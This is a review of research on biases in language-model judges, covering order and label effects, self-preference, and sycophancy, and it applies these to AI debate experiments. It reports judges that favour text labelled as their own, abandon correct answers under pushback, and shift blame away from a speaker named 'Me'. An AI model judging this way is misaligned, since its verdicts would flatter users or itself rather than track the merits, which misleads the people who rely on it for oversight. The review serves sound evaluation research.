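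*BayesJudge* also estimates the size of each bias, using a model close to the log-odds formula given earlier for biased judges. On that formula's scale, the pull *b* towards the second text is about 4.7 for Haiku, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.2 for DeepSeek. With Haiku's pull, a text that would win 88% of the time before an unbiased judge would win about 6% of the time if placed first. Haiku's true pull could be even higher, because in a simulated test the method estimated a pull of 4 as 2.8.

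This is hard to reconcile with the results of Norman and colleagues, who also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured an unremarkable bias of 0.041. On the same scale, the *BayesJudge* counts come to about 0.40, again assuming 1,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's measured bias also varies between studies. It leaned towards the second text in *BayesJudge* and in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The studies used different prompts and texts, and either could explain the discrepancies. A measurement of position bias applies to a judge with a particular prompt and kind of text, so anyone planning a debate experiment would need to measure it again on their own transcripts.

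### Order effects with a single text

When a judge scores each text separately, there is no order of texts to bias the score. But a judge that uses a rubric still reads a list of options, typically descriptions of what earns each score from 1 to 5. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of that list affects the scores, using six open models and four datasets.

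Each model judged every text ten times, with the list of scores rotated so that each score appeared in each position exactly twice. This cancels out any preference for a particular score, so a judge that ignores the order should pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When models scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores.

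These biases look small compared with Haiku's, but reordering the rubric still changed which of several answers ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. A debate judge that scores each debater and compares the totals could have the same weakness.

### A place or a label

Most order swaps leave the labels in place, so the first text is always "Assistant A" or "Solution 1" and the second is always "Assistant B" or "Solution 2". A judge that always picks the second text may therefore be favoring its label, not its position. In *BayesJudge*, the prompts labeled the first text A and the second B in both orders, so Haiku's preference could be for the position, the label or both.

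The forum post *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes an experiment in which the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 classified snippets from film reviews as negative or positive. The options were "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and the model nearly always chose "(B) Positive". It got 100% of the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones.

To test whether Llama 2 preferred cheerful answers, the experimenters changed the options to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". It now leaned towards "(B) Negative", which ruled out cheerfulness and suggested a preference for the last option. They then listed (B) above (A). Llama 2 still chose (B), with somewhat less confidence, although a preference for the last option should have made it switch to (A). When they replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", it classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96%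 of the negative ones correctly.

The same reasoning works for a judge comparing two texts. Let *m* be the merit of text X, *b* the judge's bonus for first place and *k* its bonus for the label A, all in log-odds. X scores *m* + *b* + *k* when it comes first as A, and *m* − *b* − *k* when it comes second as B. An ordinary swap therefore measures only the sum *b* + *k*. If the two bonuses are equal in size but opposite in sign, they cancel and the judge looks unbiased. A third prompt, with X first but labeled B, gives *m* + *b* − *k*, which is enough to separate *b* from *k*.

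Xu and colleagues' rotation does something similar for rubrics by putting each score in every position. Their results are therefore good evidence that some judges respond to position itself, while the Llama 2 experiment shows that a label can produce what at first looks like position bias.

### Why the order might matter

One proposed cause is that the model assigns some answer tokens (the words or word fragments it produces one at a time) a higher probability than others, independently of the texts. Commenters on the Llama 2 post suggested that the model had learned from multiple-choice tests, whose authors supposedly favour B. One recalled a school test on which B was the correct answer to 38% of the questions. The relabelling experiment gives decent support for a token preference in that model, though P and N are also the initials of the words they stand for, which may have made the task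 easier. The explanation about test authors is only a guess, and it can't account for judges that prefer the first position or for the rubric results.

Another proposed explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its text as it processes each word. In most language models, attention covers only earlier text, so a judge can use the first answer when processing the second but not the reverse. This asymmetry makes an order effect possible in almost any such judge, but it doesn't determine which position benefits. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favours the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last, so training must matter too. Shi and colleagues found that longer answers hardly increased the bias, which suggests that judges aren't simply losing track of earlier text. A direct test would be to change the attention pattern and see whether the bias disappears,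 which is roughly what a remedy called PINE does.

Feng and colleagues offer a less mechanical explanation, which they call situational preference. On their account, the judge has no fixed standard for a question and forms a new one for each pair of answers. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first reduced order inconsistency by 16.1%, which fits this explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

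Written reasoning doesn't reliably reduce position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges that reasoned before a pairwise verdict with judges that answered at once. Answering at once always reduced the mean squared difference between the two orders, even where it increased the average difference. Large swings dominate the squared measure, so perhaps praising one text early in the reasoning leads a judge to an extreme verdict, though the results don't establish this.

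Shaik and colleagues recorded the judge's internal activations just before it gave its verdict in the first order, and trained a simple linear classifier on them to predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for Qwen3-8B. It beat a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, the odds it gave each answer, the lengths of the answers and the verdict itself. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a verdict is sensitive to order. But Shaik and colleagues stress that the judge may not use this information, and that the experiment doesn't identify what causes the flips.

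### From short answers to long debates

These experiments compare two separately written texts that each appear once, so the numbers are hard to apply to debate transcripts. With two answers, "first" and "not last" mean the same thing. In a debate with three speeches a side, one debater speaks first and the other may speak last, so a judge could be swayed by both first impressions and the most recent speech. Order swaps on short answers can't show which effect would be stronger.

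The speeches also respond to each other, so reversing the order can't separate the judge's bias from the real advantage of being able to reply.

Shi and colleagues found that length hardly affects position bias when models judge chat answers and software tasks, but this may not hold for a debate transcript many times longer. Labels may matter more in a debate than in a short comparison, because a name such as "Debater B" recurs with each of that debater's speeches, while the two sides' speeches alternate. Experimenters could test this easily by swapping the names without moving the speeches.

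How often position decides a debate will also depend on how much easier the true answer is to defend than the false one, which comparisons of short answers don't measure. Debate judges usually have to choose a side, so a judge that would otherwise call a close comparison a tie may choose a debater based on the order of the transcript.

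## Authorship experiments: do model judges favour themselves?

The effect of authorship is harder to isolate than that of position, because a text by another model may also differ in quality. Research on egocentric bias has largely tried to solve this problem, and estimates of the bias have shrunk as controls have improved.

### Recognising one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) made the best-known early claim, that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw unlabelled pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and was asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for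 guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

All three models favoured their own summaries, and better writing can't explain all of this. Suppose two models judge quality accurately, and one wrote the better summary in 60% of pairs. It would pick its own summary 60% of the time and the other would pick its own 40% of the time, which adds up to 100%. The actual sums were higher, so in some pairs both models preferred their own. Different style preferences could still be the reason, since a model that favours short summaries may also write them.

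To test the causal claim, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models recognised their own writing. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, training each model to give the number of the summary it had written, and accuracy rose above 90%. Although the training task never mentioned quality, each model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. The effect also appeared in the news collection that the model hadn't trained on.

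As controls, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer at random, or to always answer "1". These copies fell on the same line. The training had not made the models better writers either: on average, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned ones.

The experiment is good evidence that training a model to recognise its own text makes it prefer that text, but weaker evidence that untrained models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The recognition and quality questions had nearly the same wording and the same permitted answers, "1" or "2", so a model trained to output the number of its own summary for the first question may have done the same for the second. Position bias was also severe. Before fine-tuning, swapping the order of the summaries reversed Llama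 2's preference in 89% of pairs and GPT-3.5's in 58%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged each model's confidence over both orders, which balances the positions but leaves a faint signal. They say their experiments support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it.

Self-recognition may also be less general than these results suggest. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

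### Familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ (here *n* = *N*),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4. A model usually writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

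Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this explanation on eight models in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Compared with human evaluators, the models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, egocentric bias is a by-product of a preference for predictable text. In a debate, the same preference would help any debater whose style is predictable to the judge, including a different model with similar training.

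Perplexity seems to be only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges that compare answers in different languages, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. With the perplexity gap held fixed, an English answer still did better against a Chinese answer than against another English one. That study concerns language, not authorship, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a similar result for self-preference, which correlated more strongly with self-recognition and output length than with perplexity.

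### Justified and unjustified preference

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers. According to Żatuchin, they found that most of the strong judges' self-preference was warranted because their answers were right.

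Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" instead and measures bias as the score a judge gives its own response minus the gold score. Other language models produced the gold judgments, which may therefore be biased too. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced the measured bias by a third to a half, which suggests that style accounts for much of it.

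A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two kinds of preference when the right answer is known. A judge compares its own answer with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The judge's answer is right on 60 questions, and it picks its own answer on 54 of those. On the other 40, it picks its own answer 20 times. In total it picks its own answer 74 times, while a perfect judge would have done so 60 times.

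Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is the better one. LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge picks its own answer on those questions. ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is how often it does so on the rest. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, because the judge wrongly picked its own answer on 20 questions and wrongly rejected it on 6.

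Egocentric bias may not explain all 20 undeserved wins. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. A judge that guessed blindly on those questions would have an ILSP of 50% and no egocentric bias.

### A control for hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues therefore compare how the judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats other models' wrong answers. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, and find another model whose answer also lost to that reference. The judge then compares this substitute with the reference. The researchers subtract the probability that the judge picks the substitute from the probability that it picks its own answer, which leaves the part of its preference that depends on authorship. If several substitutes are available, they average over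 them. They use a paired *t*-test to check whether the mean difference is reliably above zero.

The made-up example can be extended in the same way, this time with substitutes for the right answers too:

| | Picks of the judge's own answer | Picks of the substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (60 questions) | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Answer is wrong (40 questions) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 67 | 7 |

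Only 4 of the 20 undeserved wins now depend on authorship. The 3 extra wins on the other questions are correct verdicts, so they don't harm accuracy, but they raise the model's position in a ranking. Altogether, authorship gives the judge's own model 7 extra wins and lowers the number of correct verdicts from 75 with the substitutes to 74 with the judge's own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias survived. In 44% of the tests there was no bias or a negative one, and about half of the tests were no longer statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between judges:

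| Judge and task | ILSP before the control | After the control | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open-ended instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points | 2,261 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points | 2,341 |
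| GPT-4, summaries from CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
| GPT-4, summaries from XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The 10.4% is less damning than it sounds, because the original measure counts every mistaken vote a judge casts for itself as bias, including those that random guessing would produce. The remaining bias of about 20 points is still substantial, and it tended to be greater in larger models. Asking judges to reason in writing first didn't reliably reduce the bias, and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

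The last two rows come from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better. GPT-3.5's results were negative too. I wouldn't read these results as evidence that the GPT models are biased against their own summaries, because the control is weakest on this kind of task. Unlike two wrong answers in mathematics, two summaries that lose to the same reference can differ a lot in quality, so the substitutes may have been better than the judge's own.

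Roytburg and colleagues checked for mismatches between judges and their substitutes, and found that their win rates correlated at 0.85 across judges and datasets. They also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent though noisier results. This second check is useful for debate because it holds the answer fixed. A judge that made a mistake on a problem will probably accept the same mistake in another model's work, which is a preference for its own answer. If a bias remains when both texts give that answer, it must come from something else in the text.

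### Self-preference under rubrics

In rubric-based evaluation, the judge decides whether a single text meets each of a list of criteria. Having no rival text to compare might reduce egocentric bias. Pombal and colleagues tested for the bias in 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a text on a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own texts by the rate for texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

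On IFEval, where a program can check criteria such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically significant. The ratios were larger on LiveCodeBench, where the criteria were hidden tests that code had to pass. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio looks so large partly because 97% of its verdicts were correct. When a judge rarely passes other models' programs wrongly, even a modest error rate on its own programs gives a large ratio.

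Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures are just harder to spot, since it fails mainly on difficult problems. They grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. From the hardest group to the easiest, GPT-5's ratios were 13.7, 14.7, 7.4 and 0, so general difficulty explains only some of the effect.

This control doesn't account for blind spots specific to one model. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when writing a program, it may repeat the error when judging that program. Another model's failed program is more likely to contain a mistake that GPT-5 can detect. The ratio would then reflect a preference for GPT-5's own answer, not for its own text. Substitutes with the same mistake, as in Roytburg and colleagues' check, would help separate these two preferences.

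Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. They took the majority verdict of five models as the reference and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself over 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Both Llama 4 judges scored their own texts more harshly than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that penalise a response for doing something wrong.

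Pombal and colleagues tested open models in several formats on IFEval and found that self-preference was considerably stronger when the judge compared two texts directly than when it used a rubric. This matters for debate, where the judge usually chooses between two sides.

### A shared taste for model-written text

A judge may prefer its own text to a person's because it favours model-written text in general. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. They chose the model's description far more often than people did. The researchers called this "AI–AI bias".

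The same five models had written the descriptions, so Żatuchin could look for egocentric bias in the results. The results can be arranged in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, where each cell shows how often that judge chose that writer's text over the human one. Some writers do well with every judge, and some judges choose model-written text more often, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium is any advantage that remains on the diagonal, where writer and judge are the same model, after allowing for both effects. In a full grid, it equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others.

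Over 21,828 choices, the premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test this estimate, Żatuchin recalculated the premium under all 120 ways of pairing the judges with the writers, and 17 of them gave a pooled premium at least as large as the observed one. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

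The preference that the judges shared was far larger. Each of the five model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

The reanalysis also shows how position bias can look like a bias about authorship. Llama 3.1 70B appeared biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them about 20 percentage points less often than the other judges did. But its verdict changed with the order of presentation on 72% of these descriptions, compared with an average of 26% for the other judges. Always choosing the same position pulls a win rate towards 50%. Among items where the verdict was the same in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the other judges did.

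These results cover five models from before 2025, and Żatuchin declares a commercial interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. But the data and calculations are public, so others can check them.

Żatuchin ran the same test on an older grid from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using passages that they or other models had written, and found an own-model premium of about 15 points. But a model's passage will usually contain the answer the model already believes. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, every description of a product used the same facts, so the judge had no prior answer to favour. The contrast suggests that belief accounts for much of the 15 points, although the two experiments differ in other ways and models also favoured passages from their own family.

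A general preference for model-written text helps both sides when two models debate. If one model's style is more appealing, it has an advantage with every judge that has this preference. The preference would matter more if a person debated a model.

### Changing only the label

The cleanest way to hold quality fixed is to keep the text the same and change what the judge is told about its author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model make 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The judges rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection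 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but most other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. This reduced the average advantage for a judge's own selections to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

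Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong. All the sentences came from the same list, so there is no reason to expect the wording of a judge's own selections to be more predictable to it.

In the second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Each selection appeared with both labels, so quality could not affect the comparison. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points, while the true source made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for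 the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label.

The effect was smaller in a follow-up in which judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label's effect may therefore depend on what the judge is rating.

In *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok showed no self-preference on average when they graded plans for defending computer networks on a six-level scale. The same four models had written the plans, and the researchers rotated the names so that each evaluator saw its own name on another model's plan. On average, ChatGPT graded these plans 0.33 levels higher than the same plans without a name and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini graded them 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The average change across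 all four was zero, and Malacaria and Zhang conclude that self-preference may not exist among these evaluators.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on only 27 comparisons per evaluator, and Malacaria and Zhang give no margins of error for the changes. The unnamed grades came from sets of eight plans that included a deliberately poor one, while the renamed test used only the four models' plans. The evaluators were told to grade comparatively, so if they saw only those four plans, the absence of weak ones could have lowered the grades they gave and hidden a bonus for their own name.

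The labels also meant different things. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, but the name "Claude" has that effect on Claude only if the model identifies with it. A name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe earlier work by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, which looked like self-preference in Claude and self-criticism in Gemini. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped labels in 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the false labels on one news collection, but there was no clear effect on the other collection or with Llama 2.

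The cybersecurity evaluators responded much more to a claim about a plan's quality than to a claim about its author. When Malacaria and Zhang called the deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average grade rose by 1.68 levels.

### The best-supported form of egocentric bias

The evidence is strongest for a preference for text labelled as the judge's own. Chae and colleagues found this preference in all ten judges, and their design rules out quality, style and familiarity as causes. But debate transcripts normally use speaker names such as "Debater A" and "Debater B", which don't tell the judge whether it wrote either side. The bias becomes a risk if the experimenter reveals who wrote the speeches, or if a model judges a debate in the same conversation in which it wrote one side's speeches.

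For unlabelled text, the evidence supports a self-preference in some judges but not in all, and an average near zero across judges can hide this. In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled experiment, the advantage judges gave their own selections varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, about as large as the label effect. Żatuchin cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality in which eight favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. Bias towards related models may be more consistent, since two other studies Żatuchin cites found advantages of about 3 to 12 points for models from the judge's own family. An experimenter who uses one model as both judge and debater in cross-play should therefore measure that model's bias rather than rely on an average.

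Some of the largest effects with unlabelled text, such as GPT-5's leniency towards its own failed programs, could arise because the judge repeats its own mistake. This preference for its own answer is harder to establish as a cause, because most authorship experiments vary the text and the answer together. It would also be a bigger problem in debate, since it can persist in self-play and when transcripts are anonymous.

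## Opinion and rebuttal experiments: sycophancy in model judges

A sycophantic judge gives up its answer too easily, while a judge that favours its own answer is too hard to persuade.

To test for sycophancy, experimenters keep the evidence fixed, add a cue about what somebody thinks, and count the verdicts that change. The cue can be an opinion ("I think A is right"), an identity (one of the speakers is the user), a claimed majority ("90% of people prefer A") or a protest after the verdict ("Are you sure?"). The cue usually supports an answer the judge didn't choose, because one that agrees with the judge wouldn't change the verdict. Repeating the question without the cue shows how many verdicts change by chance.

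These designs don't all measure the same thing. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and note that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour.

### Deference or a reasonable update

A changed verdict doesn't prove sycophancy, since a judge should change its mind when it hears a good argument. Separating the two takes four versions of the same case. In the holiday debate, they could be:

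| | No argument | With the argument about the passport |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion given | Starting verdict | Effect of the argument |
| User says the answer is Alaska | Effect of the opinion | Effect of both |

Comparing the columns shows how much the argument influences the judge, and comparing the rows shows how much the judge defers to the user. An argument should influence the judge by about the same amount whoever makes it, and a sound argument should have more influence than a plausible but mistaken one. A user's opinion without an argument should influence the judge only as much as the user's knowledge warrants, and an assigned debater's bare assertion should have no influence.

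### What training contributes

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early account, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, adding "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. None of these users gave a reason for their opinion, so the experiments don't show how the assistants would have responded to a good argument.

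Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human-preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a regression on these labels to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6%. People also preferred truthful responses.

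The researchers also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. A preference model is a judge because it scores responses. A user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the model scored one response that agreed and one that corrected the user. It scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the correction was brief and unexplained. That figure overstates sycophancy because the researchers had selected the agreeing responses for persuasiveness. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

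Preference training can't be the whole cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that the model was already sycophantic before it. Using the preference model from that training to pick the best of many responses even reduced two of the three forms they measured.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed the behaviour through training. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to the released assistants. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how firmly the model held its answer and how far a suggestion moved it:

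gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. The gap corresponds to the merit *m* in the earlier formula for biased judges, and the push corresponds to the bias *b*.

Every base model already shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. It also made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives about two to twenty times larger, so the models changed their answers less often even when a claim shifted them just as much. A judge that rarely changes its verdict can therefore simply be firm, in which case good arguments will have trouble moving it too.

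Much of the effect came from merely mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it shifted models at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B. An experiment that doesn't control for mentioning an answer will overestimate deference.

Objecting after the model had answered gave a different result. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their answers, even among the fifth that they held most firmly. Naming an alternative was more effective. "I think the answer is B" persuaded the released models on 12% to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

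Models don't learn to give way from preference training alone. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and preference training then weakened it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues tested small models that answered with a single letter, so judges that reason at length could behave differently.

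### The same argument as a rebuttal or side by side

The most useful comparison for debate presents the same disagreement in two ways. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. For each model, they collected questions on which another model had reached a different answer. In the conversational version, the user replied to the model with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final answer. In the judging version, the model received both answers in a single message and was asked to choose the more accurate one.

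Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in conversation than side by side. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% of the time side by side. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 23.5% and 13.4%. DeepSeek-V3's difference was not statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini abandoned a correct answer less often in conversation (26.8%) than side by side (35.7%). The log-odds of abandoning a correct answer were about 1.7 higher in conversation for Llama and 0.7 higher for GPT-4.1.

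Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the user's reply contained and how it was worded. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| How the opposing answer arrived | Model gave up a right answer | Model gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Reply with half of the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Reply with the answer only, in formal wording | 16% | 32% |
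| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The models' responses to the three formal replies look like reasonable updating, since replies with more reasoning changed more answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored the quality of both arguments in a sample of 319 cases. The models tended to switch answers when the opposing argument scored higher and to keep their answers when it scored lower.

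The last row is much harder to defend, because the models were responding to differences in wording rather than to the merits. "The answer should be C" contains no more evidence than the formal reply with only an answer, yet it made models abandon a right answer almost five times as often. The formal reply asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may have helped it keep its answer, and the blunt one may have sounded like a correction from someone who knew the answer.

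Most of this doesn't show up in average accuracy. When half the original answers are right, accuracy ends up at about 62% with the side-by-side format and about 59% with the reply "The answer should be C". The blunt reply's result is only slightly lower because it also overturns nearly all the wrong answers.

Kim and Khashabi nearly fill all four cells of the earlier table, but their two formats differ in more than deference. In the conversational format, the model has already committed to an answer, and the opposing argument comes last. The user who sends the full reasoning only asks the model to assess it and doesn't claim to agree with it. Some of the difference in results between the formats may therefore come from the order of the messages rather than from anyone's opinion.

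It matters where a debater's speech goes in the judge's prompt. If the experimenter sends each speech as a new message and asks for a provisional verdict after each one, each speech after the first arrives as a challenge to the judge's latest answer, and the last speaker may gain an advantage unrelated to the argument. If the judge reads the whole transcript in one message and gives one verdict, neither side can challenge a verdict, though position bias can still favour one of them. Experimenters could measure the difference by presenting the same finished debates both ways.

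### A speaker called "Me"

A prompt can also show a judge whose side the user is on without stating an opinion. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested this by changing one speaker's name to "Me". They used arguments between Wikipedia editors. Human annotators had marked exactly one personal attack in each argument, always in the last message. The conversations had two to nine speakers, and guessing would identify the attacker 36.1% of the time.

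Four models judged each conversation with the original usernames, with the attacker renamed "Me", and with each of the other speakers renamed "Me" in turn. Nothing else in the transcript changed. The models had to say whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. In half of the conditions, Farzi and colleagues removed the attacking message so that the models had to rely on the earlier messages.

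The table gives the share of verdicts that named the attacker, first with the usernames and then with the attacker as "Me":

| Judge | Blame, attack shown | Blame, attack hidden | Who attacked, attack shown | Who attacked, attack hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% → 42.8% | 46.5% → 24.9% | 76.2% → 52.1% | 45.1% → 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% → 45.2% | 47.9% → 30.3% | 76.4% → 71.4% | 47.6% → 40.2% |
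| Mistral-7B | 59.9% → 56.8% | 46.4% → 39.5% | 75.3% → 77.8% | 46.1% → 46.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% → 75.8% | 51.6% → 50.6% | 86.2% → 87.0% | 46.8% → 49.8% |

Llama and Qwen were strongly biased in favour of "Me" when assigning blame, while GPT-4.1 mini's judgments barely changed. In the pooled results, blame for the attacker fell by 8.2 points when the judge could see the attack and by 9.9 when it couldn't. The simple averages of the four judges' drops are larger, at 10.8 and 11.8, so the pooled figures presumably weight the judges unequally. The drop persisted when the researchers counted only cases in which the judge had recognised an attack.

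The design includes no argument that could justify a changed verdict, so a change can't be explained as reasonable updating. The corpus has no true answer about who is to blame, but the comparison works without one because a fair judge would blame the same person under either name.

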